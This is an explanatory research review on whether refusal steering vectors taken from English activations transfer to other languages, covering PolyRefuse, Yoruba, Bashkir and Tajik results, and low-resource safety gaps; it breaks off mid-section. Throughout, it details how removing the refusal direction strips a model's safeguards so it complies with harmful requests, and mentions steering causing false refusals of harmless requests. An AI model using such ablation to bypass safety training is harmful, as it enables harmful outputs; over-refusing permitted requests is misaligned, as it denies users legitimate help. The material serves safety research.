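# Do steering vectors taken from English work in other languages?

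## What is a steering vector, and what counts as working in another language?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to or remove from a language model's internal state while it generates text, to change how it behaves. Depending on the vector, the model may refuse more or fewer requests, write more cheerfully, or flatter the user less. The model's trained weights don't change, and the effect ends when the intervention stops. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering, which changes the internal state, with the more familiar methods of fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input.

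Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, observe that researchers almost always extract steering vectors from English text and assume that they generalise to other languages. Yet Qwen3-32B, the model studied in that paper, supports more than 100 languages. Whether an English vector works in Thai or Swahili has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what the tester compares the steered output with.

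### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a small model used in early steering work, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the token's vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its values at a given point the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

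*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) describes the residual stream as a running sum of the layers' outputs. Steering relies on this by adding another vector to the sum. A vector added at layer 15, for example, reaches every later layer along with the model's own contributions.

### Computing the vector

The usual recipe is difference in means. Researchers run the model on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, record the activations at one layer and one token position, average each group, and subtract:

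v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, 4). The subtraction largely cancels what the two groups have in common, such as being short English instructions. It leaves all the average differences between the two sets of texts, including accidental ones.

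Real studies use more texts, but not many more. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in each language. They dropped harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, since these would have made the difference between the two sets less clear. They then had one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position, using several positions at the end of the instruction. They tested the candidates on 32 other prompts and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most without changing the model's next-token probabilities too much. A "refusal vector" is therefore the result of a small search that selects a layer and token position as well as a direction.

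A difference of one layer can matter. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) plotted activations for refusing and non-refusing answers in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The two kinds of answer became visibly separate between layers 9 and 10.

Researchers can also train a steering vector by optimisation, and Cheng and colleagues cite work in which trained vectors steer better than those from difference in means. But difference in means takes little compute and is easy to interpret, and the multilingual studies of refusal rely on it.

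### Addition and removal

Having a vector, researchers can use it in two ways. Addition pushes the activations along it:

x' = x + αv

Here x is the activation at some token, x' the altered activation, and α a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. Removal, which many papers call ablation, deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the vector:

x' = x − v̂v̂ᵀx

The symbol v̂ stands for v rescaled to length 1, and v̂ᵀx is the component of x along it, a single number.

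The vector v = (3, 4) from above has length 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If a new request produces the activation x = (2, 1), its component along v̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Addition with α = 1 gives (5, 5), whose component along v̂ is 7. Removal subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component is 0.

Suppose a different request starts at (5, 5). Addition takes it to (8, 9), with a component of 12, while removal takes it to (0.8, −0.6) again. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while removal gives every activation the same component. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a major limitation of addition, which is that it doesn't adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present. If harmful requests in Thai start further from the refusal side than the same requests in English, a shift that is large enough in English may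 be too small in Thai.

The strength α raises a similar problem. Yoo and colleagues measured the average length of Qwen3-32B's activations at layer 32 and found 123 for Greek and 184 for Chinese. A steering vector added at the same strength is therefore about 50% larger relative to the activations in Greek than in Chinese. They adjusted the strength for each language to account for this. If a study does not, some of the difference it finds between languages may come from differences in relative strength.

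The two operations can also differ in where they are applied. Wang and colleagues added a refusal vector at only one layer but removed it at every layer and token position, following the procedure of the earlier English work. Adding a refusal vector is a possible safeguard, while removing one is an attack on the safeguards a model already has. A vector may work well for one operation and poorly for the other, so the claim that it transfers is incomplete unless we know which operation the study used.

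### Where the method came from

The idea is older than today's large language models. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators of the mid-2010s, in which researchers changed a face's expression by moving along a direction in the model's internal space, and to a 2017 language model in which a single unit controlled sentiment.

Researchers developed the method for current language models in 2023. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) looked for a direction associated with factually correct statements, then shifted activations along it in selected attention heads (sub-units of the attention part of a layer) as the model answered. Independently, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love"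 and added the result while the model continued the words "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" instead of the insult it produced without steering. Subtracting the "Hate" activations was necessary, because the continuation stayed hostile when they used a blank prompt in place of "Hate".

A vector made from one pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. In their method, contrastive activation addition, both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, so they differ in little besides the behaviour. The resulting vectors changed Llama 2's sycophancy, hallucination, refusal and four other behaviours.

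In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Removing it makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers have since tested this refusal direction across languages more closely than any other steering vector.

All or nearly all of this work used English. The contrast pairs were English words and questions, and the harmful prompts came from English collections. Wang and colleagues note that research on refusal mechanisms had left their behavior across languages largely unexplored.

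### Source, target and "low-resource" languages

A vector's source language is the language of the texts researchers compute it from. The target language is the language they steer and test the model in. A native vector is one computed from texts in the target language. For a test in Swahili, it would be computed from Swahili texts.

A "low-resource language" is roughly one with little digital text for training, but studies set the cutoff differently. Yoo and colleagues classify languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web: above 1% is high-resource, 0.1% to 1% is medium, and below 0.1% is low. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) instead refers to a scale by Pratik Joshi and colleagues that runs from class 0, the least resourced, to class 5, the most.

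These schemes can disagree with each other and with what people expect. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has about 5 million and is in class 3. Thai is also in class 3, yet Ivanova treats Belarusian as low-resource and objects to counting Thai as such. Yoo and colleagues classify Bengali as medium-resource in their main list but as low-resource in their list of nine languages for the steering tests. A claim that vectors "work in low-resource languages" therefore means little without the names of the languages.

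Resource level is also distinct from safety alignment. A language is safety-aligned for a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, so alignment can differ between models while the language's share of Common Crawl stays the same. When Wang and colleagues gave three models harmful requests in Korean, Gemma 2 9B complied with 7.9% of them and Llama 3.1 8B with 29.2%.

### What to compare

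If researchers steer a model with an English vector and see its behaviour change when they test it in another language, they need four sets of results before they can count the change as transfer.

- **Unsteered output in the target language.** Starting rates vary enormously. Ivanova found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 92% in Tajik before any steering. A high compliance rate after steering proves nothing by itself.
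- **Output with the English vector.** This is the case under test, ideally with a run in English alongside to show that the vector works at home.
- **Output with the native vector.** If the English vector fails and the native one succeeds, the problem lies in the transfer. If both fail, the model may be hard to steer in that language, or its texts may yield a poor vector.
- **Output with a random vector of equal length.** Any large disturbance can change what a model writes. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors matched in length as controls for this reason.

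The random vector deserves more attention than it usually gets, because steering that only breaks the model's Swahili could be mistaken for steering that makes it comply with harmful requests. Researchers commonly report a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, so a garbled reply counts as compliance. Strong steering can garble text. For example, GPT-2-XL produced near-nonsense about weddings when Turner and colleagues multiplied a wedding vector by 100. One remedy is to rate harmfulness and loss of fluency on separate scales, as Yoo and colleagues do with a judge model.

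A random control is a stricter test for addition than for removal. In 1,600 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular activation, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.025 (cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones). Removing a random direction therefore barely changes the activation, so it is an easy control for a refusal vector to beat. Adding a random vector, however, changes the activation by as much as adding a steering vector of the same length.

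The invented figures below show how the comparisons work together. They are the rates at which a model complies with harmful requests in four languages, in an example where researchers steer against refusal by adding a negative multiple of a vector.

| Language | Unsteered | English vector | Native vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 95% | 96% | 6% |
| B | 90% | 99% | 91% | 90% |
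| C | 20% | 28% | 85% | 21% |
| D | 20% | 60% | 62% | 58% |

In language A, the English vector transfers very well. Language C can be steered, but the English vector barely steers it. In language D, the English vector scores quite well, but a random vector scores nearly as well (last column), so the effect is mostly disruption.

Language B is the awkward one. The English vector raises compliance by only 9 percentage points there, against 90 in language A, which looks like a tenth of the effect. But the model was already complying with 90% of requests in language B, and no vector could have added more than 10 points. Ivanova corrects for this with a normalised effect, the share of the available room that steering uses up:

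normalised effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

For language A this gives (0.95 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.95, and for language B (0.99 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.90, so steering works almost equally well in both. The correction also prevents the opposite error of mistaking a high final rate for a strong effect. The native vector in language B ends at 91%, but its normalised effect is only 0.10 because the baseline was already 90%.

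The formula fits steering that raises a rate. When researchers add a refusal vector to lower compliance, the rate can fall by at most its starting value, so the matching calculation is (before − after) / before. A fall from 90% to 45% scores 0.5, while a fall from 4% to zero scores 1 even though only a few answers changed.

Normalising makes the measured effect noisier when the starting compliance rate is high, because few refusals remain to be overturned. The test set of Wang and colleagues has 572 harmful prompts per language. At a starting rate of 90%, only about 57 refusals remain, and a single changed answer moves the normalised effect by nearly 0.02. The normalised effect can also fall below −1. If compliance drops from 90% to 70%, for example, it is −2. A large negative value in a language with a high starting rate therefore does not necessarily mean a large drop in compliance, so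 the raw rates should appear alongside the normalised ones.

### Three things that could be true

Whether English steering vectors work in other languages is also a question about how models organise what they learn. Wang and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about refusal. The English-centric hypothesis is that a direction learned in English carries over to other languages. The universal hypothesis is stronger, and says that directions from any language the model handles are roughly equivalent. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) raises the remaining possibility, that a model's representations of safety are "siloed by language".

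If all languages share one direction, it should hardly matter which language a vector is taken from. A Thai vector should steer English about as well as an English vector steers Thai, and a vector taken from the language being steered should have no great advantage. If each language has its own direction, a vector should work only in the language it was taken from, and an English vector should do little better than a random one in other languages.

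The English-centred possibility falls between these and is the hardest to isolate. The model would have one well-developed direction, formed mostly by English training, and would use it for other languages to the extent that it connects them to English. English vectors would then work well in other languages. Vectors from other languages would be weaker versions of the English one, better for languages the model connects strongly to English, so transfer from English would work better than transfer into it. Researchers cannot distinguish this from a direction shared by all languages if they test only English vectors. They also have to compute vectors in other languages and test each one across languages, including on English.

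Even then, a vector's failure is ambiguous. If a model seldom refuses anything in Bashkir, harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts will differ little in the activations that matter for refusal, and their difference in means will be mostly noise. A vector made from that difference would fail in every language, including Bashkir, whether or not the model has a shared direction that a better vector could capture.

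A steering vector can also be partly shared across languages and partly specific to English. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the vector (3, 4), the horizontal dimension affects refusal in every language while the vertical one affects it only in English. Adding the vector would then use its full length of 5 in English but only the horizontal 3 in Thai, where the vertical 4 is at best wasted. The vector would still steer Thai, but more weakly. Raising α would make up for the loss only until the wasted part began to damage the text.

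## Does an English refusal direction work in other well-supported languages?

The refusal direction appears to be largely shared across languages. Wang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) computed a refusal vector from English prompts and used it to steer open chat models in 14 languages. Where the models already refused most harmful requests, adding the vector reduced compliance to zero or nearly zero in most languages, and removing it eliminated most refusals.

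### The PolyRefuse dataset

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called PolyRefuse for these experiments. They took harmful prompts from three English collections used in earlier refusal research (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023) and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They then used Google Translate to translate the prompts into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. Each language has the same 572 harmful test requests, so a higher compliance rate in Korean than in French could come from the translation but not from a milder set of questions.

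To check for this, they translated the harmful test prompts back into English and scored how closely the meaning matched the original, with 100 for a perfect match. Dutch scored 91 and Thai 82. Most other languages fell between the two, but Yoruba scored only 72, and Japanese and Chinese have no score. The check is also fairly lenient, because a word-for-word translation that no native speaker would write can still score almost perfectly when translated back.

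A classifier called WildGuard then labelled each reply as a refusal or as compliance. Wang and colleagues translated non-English replies into English first, so every non-English result depends on machine translation of both the prompt and the reply. Translation may also make a slightly garbled reply read more smoothly than the original.

The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi families. For three of them, the table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with before any steering.

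| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
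| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |

Yoruba, which the table omits, ranged from 57% to 83%, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a separate case.

The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of language. Qwen complied more often in English than Gemma did in any language in the table. Korean and Japanese had the highest compliance rates in all three models. Japanese text is plentiful on the web, so a shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation. Qwen also complied more often in Chinese than in English, even though it comes from a Chinese company, Alibaba.

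### Adding the English vector

When Wang and colleagues added the English refusal vector, compliance fell to near zero in most languages on all three models, and to exactly 0% in most languages on Gemma.

The Gemma result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gemma complied with few requests even before addition. Its average starting rate across the 13 languages in the table was about 3%, or 17 requests out of 572, and in English it complied with only about two. Llama is a harder test, since it started out complying with 167 of the Korean requests and 143 of the Japanese ones. Wang and colleagues single out only Yoruba for keeping a high compliance rate after addition, which implies that the Korean and Japanese rates on Llama also fell a long way.

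Adding a vector that makes a model write apologies will lower compliance in any language, whether or not the model uses the same direction when it refuses without steering. The experiment therefore shows that the English vector is enough to produce refusals in Korean, but not that ordinary Korean refusals depend on that direction.

### Removing it

Removing the English refusal direction from a model tests whether its refusals in other languages depend on that direction. If the model refused German requests through a separate German mechanism, it would still refuse them after the English direction was removed.

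Deleting the English refusal direction eliminated most refusals in other languages. Compliance rose substantially in every model and every safety-aligned language that Wang and colleagues tested, including on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, which had been among the models that refused most reliably. They describe the English vector as having "near-perfect effectiveness" at bypassing refusals in other languages. Deleting a random direction would barely change the activations, so an effect this large means that the English direction in particular plays a causal role in refusing German, Arabic or Japanese requests.

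Unsteered Llama complied with 29% of harmful requests in Korean and 2% in English, even though the same direction seems to control refusal in both languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to an earlier step, in which the model detects that a request is harmful. In many languages, models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly than in English, so the refusal mechanism is present but receives a weak signal.

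A further experiment supports this. In six languages, Wang and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests it had answered and on harmful requests it had refused. Subtracting this difference from the activations on the answered requests reduced compliance from 100%, by definition, to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model and the language. Adding it to the activations on the refused requests raised compliance from zero to between 20% and 100%. Shifting the activations could therefore usually trigger the refusal mechanism even on requests the model had originally answered. Some of these percentages probably rest on very few requests, though. Gemma, for example, had answered only about eight of the 572 harmful test requests in German.

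### German, Chinese and Thai as sources

The results so far all fit the English-centric hypothesis. Wang and colleagues tested the universal hypothesis by computing vectors from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. They chose these three because the languages differ in family and script and the models refused reliably in each.

Removing the English, German or Thai refusal vector brought compliance close to or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Adding the German or Thai vector also worked as well as adding the English one. Japanese, Korean and Russian vectors worked in most languages too, but a Yoruba vector mostly did not.

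The high starting rates in some languages don't explain these figures away. On Llama, a final rate of 90% corresponds to a normalised effect (the share of the possible increase that steering achieved) of 0.86 in Korean, where the model started at 29.2%, and 0.90 in English, where it started at 1.9%.

This adds to the English result by showing that the direction can be found without English text, so a developer with only Thai prompts could compute a vector that controls refusal in English. It also makes it very unlikely that each language has its own refusal direction.

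This result is weaker evidence about where the shared direction comes from, because when vectors from every source language push compliance to around 90%, the English vector has little room to show an advantage. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which models trained mainly on English use it as an internal intermediate step when they process other languages. A vector computed from German prompts could therefore be the English direction. It is fair to call the vectors "universal" in the sense that researchers can swap them for one another, but this doesn't settle whether the direction originates in English.

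Filtering the harmful prompts probably helped too. Qwen complied with 21% of harmful requests in Thai, but the filter kept only those it was likely to refuse, so its Thai vector reflects cases where refusal in Thai was working. Filtering is a sensible way to get a clean vector, but it doesn't show how good a vector computed from unfiltered Thai prompts would be.

### What "universal" covers

The paper's title limits the claim to "safety-aligned languages", but Wang and colleagues set no cutoff for how reliably a model must refuse in a language for it to qualify. They highlight compliance rates above 10% as a concern, and Qwen exceeds that rate in nine of the 13 languages in the table, yet they classify only Yoruba as misaligned. They also count Korean on Llama, at 29% compliance, among the languages in which the universal direction holds.

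Researchers labeled Yoruba misaligned based on compliance rates from before any steering, so the claim isn't circular, even though the definition is loose. It would be circular if they had applied the label only after the vector failed in that language. The limit also appears to be real. Ivanova later found that adding the English vector only partly restored refusal in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model had refused very little to begin with.

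Wang and colleagues go further, writing that transfer seems independent of a language's resource level. Their examples of languages with less data are Polish, Thai and Yoruba, and all but Yoruba have a moderate amount of text. They acknowledge as limitations that each language's share of the training data may affect transfer, and that the findings may not extend to languages with extremely little training data.

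All the prompts are also translations. Someone writing in Arabic may use slang, or mention local places, products and grievances that no English benchmark contains. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from low-resource languages, in which Oppong and colleagues compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions adapted to the local culture. Within each language, the two kinds of prompt had very similar representations, and both were only weakly connected to the representations that English safety training had shaped. So in those languages, the gap to English mattered more than whether the wording was literal or localised. Oppong and colleagues still recommend testing beyond translated benchmarks, and their result is weak evidence about German or Japanese, where the link to English is far stronger.

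Mistranslation is a separate risk. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed commercial models in ten languages. Some prompts got past a model's safeguards much more often in one language than their general difficulty would predict, and native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused the most extreme cases. However, overall translation quality correlated only weakly with the size of these gaps. This suggests that bad translations distort results for individual prompts more than they distort an average over 572 prompts, which is mildly reassuring for PolyRefuse.

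In the same analysis, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, the reverse of the usual expectation. Researchers therefore have to measure, for each model, whether a language is safety-aligned, which is the condition in the title of Wang and colleagues' paper.

The three models used in most of the analysis date from 2024, have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and are far less capable than today's leading systems. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on closed models because steering requires access to the activations. Size alone doesn't seem to be a barrier, since *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that vectors from English activations restored refusals in four African languages on models of up to 70 billion parameters. But training methods have also changed since 2024, and results from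 Llama 3.1 can't show how those changes affected refusal.

### Is there only one refusal direction?

Wang and colleagues took the idea that a single direction controls refusal from earlier English research. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) complicate that idea in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They point out that models decline requests for many reasons besides safety, such as when a question lacks necessary information or asks for something the model can't do. Using four benchmarks, they computed 11 refusal directions, each from a different kind of request that a model might decline.

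On Gemma 2 9B, the 11 directions were clearly different from each other, with typical cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 and some pairs nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to directions for missing information or missing abilities.

Yet adding any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed how it refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for more context or politely deflecting. The directions differed more in their effects when they were removed. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories.

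In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably. They steered with one, two, three and five directions at once and looked for the point where adding more stopped helping. They counted a reply as a success only if it was also coherent. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, for both addition and removal.

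By contrast, when the model was following an instruction to refuse everything, even five directions computed from refusing and helpful answers to harmless questions did not reliably control its refusals. Removing these directions had little effect on Llama and damaged the text on Qwen. Removing the direction for safety refusals also did little to stop the instructed refusals.

Neither paper was designed to compare languages, and neither contradicts the finding that an English vector works in German or Korean. PolyRefuse contains harmful requests and measures safety refusals, the kind of refusal for which one direction is enough. Koyejo's data provide similar evidence for closed models. A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden causes behind many measurements, found that models refuse different types of harm mainly through one shared mechanism. This evidence comes only from behaviour,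 so it can't show that the mechanism is a direction in the activations.

The newer work narrows the result. The English vector is a direction for refusing harmful requests, and we shouldn't expect it to control every kind of refusal. If a Japanese user asks a question that is too vague to answer, a model may decline for reasons that the vector hardly affects. PolyRefuse doesn't include such vague questions.

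Wang, Miehling and colleagues extracted directions from the same data in three ways. All three gave good control on Qwen, and two did on Llama. If several directions can control the same refusals within one model, then the German, Chinese and Thai experiments don't prove that an English vector and a Thai vector are the same direction, even though both work. Testing that requires comparing the vectors themselves, and Wang and colleagues found them to be roughly parallel across languages.

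John Hewitt of Columbia University raises a more general objection in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength at which it is added. A vector's success at steering is therefore poor evidence about how the model represents the behaviour. This is a good reason to be cautious about phrases like "the model's refusal direction", but the objection is weaker here than for many other steering studies. Hewitt trained the vector to have this property, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged activations on ordinary prompts. Their strongest evidence also comes from removing the direction, which involves no strength setting.

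### False refusals

The compliance rates for adding the direction cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would score 0% and appear perfectly safe.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes false refusals of harmless requests as a known limitation of refusal steering. Joad and colleagues measured how refusals of harmful and harmless requests change together. They used 100 prompts of each kind, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. As they increased the strength of addition, both refusal rates rose in parallel until they approached their maximum. This happened with all 11 directions, so choosing a different one did not avoid the problem.

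Other methods may do better. The paper on fine-tuned models proposes a technique called SPECTRA and tests it on 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The rate of false refusals hardly changed on all but one of the models. It rose by 1.3 percentage points on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned on financial data, which was also the model whose safety improved the most.

Task performance is easier to preserve. In the experiments on African languages, steering lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by less than 0.35 percentage points. But MMLU measures whether a model answers exam questions correctly, so a model could keep its score and still refuse ordinary requests in conversation.

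Using one vector in many languages makes the trade-off harder to manage, because the model is safer in some languages than in others before steering. On Llama, a strength high enough to fix the Korean problem may be far higher than necessary for Spanish. The model would then refuse Spanish speakers' harmless requests with almost no gain in safety.

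## What happens to refusal steering in low-resource languages and other scripts?

In languages where a model rarely refuses harmful requests, adding the English refusal vector cuts compliance by only about half. The first evidence came from Yoruba. When Wang and colleagues added the English vector to Gemma 2 9B, compliance with harmful Yoruba requests fell from 58% to 28%, while in most other languages it fell to zero. German and Thai vectors also left more compliance in Yoruba than in other languages, so English wasn't an unusually bad source.

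Removing the refusal direction worked somewhat better. On the same model, removing the English direction raised compliance with Yoruba prompts from 57% to 87%, a normalised effect of 0.70. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised it above 90%.

Testing only Yoruba can't show whether the cause is specific to that language, so Ivanova translated PolyRefuse into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian. All three languages use the Cyrillic alphabet, which helps to separate the effect of script from that of resources. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the machine translations, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

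### Adding the English vector

The table shows the rate of compliance with harmful requests before and after adding the steering vector. The last column divides the drop in compliance by the starting rate, so 1 means compliance fell to zero.

| Language | Model | Before | After | Normalised fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5 14B | 24.7% | 1% | 0.96 |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5 14B | 87.9% | 41% | 0.53 |
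| Tajik | Qwen2.5 14B | 92.0% | 43% | 0.53 |
| Yoruba | Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 28% | 0.52 |

Compliance fell least in Belarusian (24 percentage points) and most in Tajik (49). The order reverses when each fall is measured as a share of the starting rate, because Belarusian compliance was lower to begin with. Ivanova describes the effect as weakest in Tajik, which did have the highest final compliance rate, but compliance fell by the same proportion in Tajik and Bashkir.

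Steering is a poor safeguard in Bashkir and Tajik, where the steered model still complies with more than 40% of harmful requests. But the results are fairly good evidence of a shared mechanism, because adding a vector computed without any Tajik text raised the model's refusal rate on harmful Tajik requests from 8% to 57%. The experiment did not measure false refusals, though.

### Removing vectors from each language

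Ivanova also computed a vector from each of the four languages and removed each vector in turn while the model answered in all four. Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was so high before any vector was removed that the table gives normalised effects instead of raw rates.

| Vector from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
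| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

In Bashkir, the English vector raised compliance from 87.9% to 97.7%. That is an increase of less than 10 percentage points, but refusals fell by 81%, from about 69 to 13.

The English vector had the largest effect in every column, including those for the other three languages. Even in Belarusian, where the native vector works well, the English one works slightly better. A developer who has trouble steering Bashkir or Tajik can't assume that a vector from the language itself will help.

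Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik vectors don't reliably control refusal in any language. This seems too harsh for Tajik. Removing the Tajik vector raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, both far beyond the margin of error, so the vector evidently captures part of the refusal direction. The Bashkir vector captures much less, and removing it in Bashkir increased refusals from 69 to about 159. Perhaps it mostly reflects something else, such as how well the model understood the request.

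### Why a Bashkir vector fails in Bashkir

Qwen complies with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir, so it treats them much like harmless ones. Ivanova found that the activations for the two kinds of request overlap heavily, so the difference between their means is mostly noise. Keeping only the harmful prompts that Qwen refuses can't help much, because it refuses few of the Bashkir ones.

The choice of layer adds to the problem. Ivanova took the English vector from layer 30, but the Bashkir signal most resembles the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at layers 20 to 25. Both languages may therefore have a refusal signal that doesn't show up clearly at layer 30.

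The English vector avoids both difficulties. It comes from a language in which the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, so the two groups are far apart. It can work in Bashkir even if the model doesn't recognise harm in that language, as long as the later layers respond to the added refusal signal.

### Recognising harm without refusing

That account suggests that models may represent harm in low-resource languages, but too weakly to trigger refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this by extending PolyRefuse to 23 languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. They used the 7-to-9-billion-parameter Qwen, Gemma and Llama models that Wang and colleagues studied. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

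They computed one vector from ten high-resource languages, including English, and measured each prompt's component along it. In most languages, a random harmful prompt had a higher component than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. Even the weakest low-resource results were far above the 50% expected by chance, but harmful prompts had lower components in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

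A model can recognise harm and still comply, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model refuses when a request's component along the refusal vector exceeds 10. Harmful requests average 12 in English but 6 in Khmer, and harmless ones average 2 in both. The two groups are easy to tell apart in Khmer, but the model answers both because both are below 10. Adding 5 along the vector would raise the harmful Khmer requests to 11 and the harmless ones to only 7. Adding 3 might be enough for a borderline request in English, but it would raise the harmful Khmer requests to only 9, and the model would still answer them.

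Aziz and colleagues found that refusals in Qwen peaked at a higher steering strength in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Part of the shortfall in Bashkir and Tajik may therefore come from steering too weakly, although nobody has tested this in those two languages.

They then built a classifier that adds the vector when a prompt looks harmful and removes it when the prompt looks harmless. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything would score zero. Each figure is an average over the six low-resource languages.

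| Model | Unsteered | High-resource data only | Plus 64 examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

On Llama, steering without any examples from the target language made things worse. Sixty-four examples, half of them harmful, were enough to reverse this.

Increasing the steering strength or improving the classifier won't fix every case. On Qwen, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts, and the method added the vector to them. But 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts received the vector and still got an answer. The steps after detection must also be failing in Amharic, at least at the strength used.

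English alone may not be the best source. On Qwen and Gemma, removing the pooled vector reduced refusals more than removing the English one did. The pooled vector also works on prompts that aren't plain translations. IndoSafety is a set of harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Adding the pooled vector to every prompt in this set raised refusals from 6% to 71.5% on Qwen and from 14.9% to 92.7% on Gemma.

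### Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa

In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Godwin Faruna used a variant of addition that raises the component along the English refusal vector to a minimum level α:

x' = x + max(0, α − v̂ᵀx) v̂

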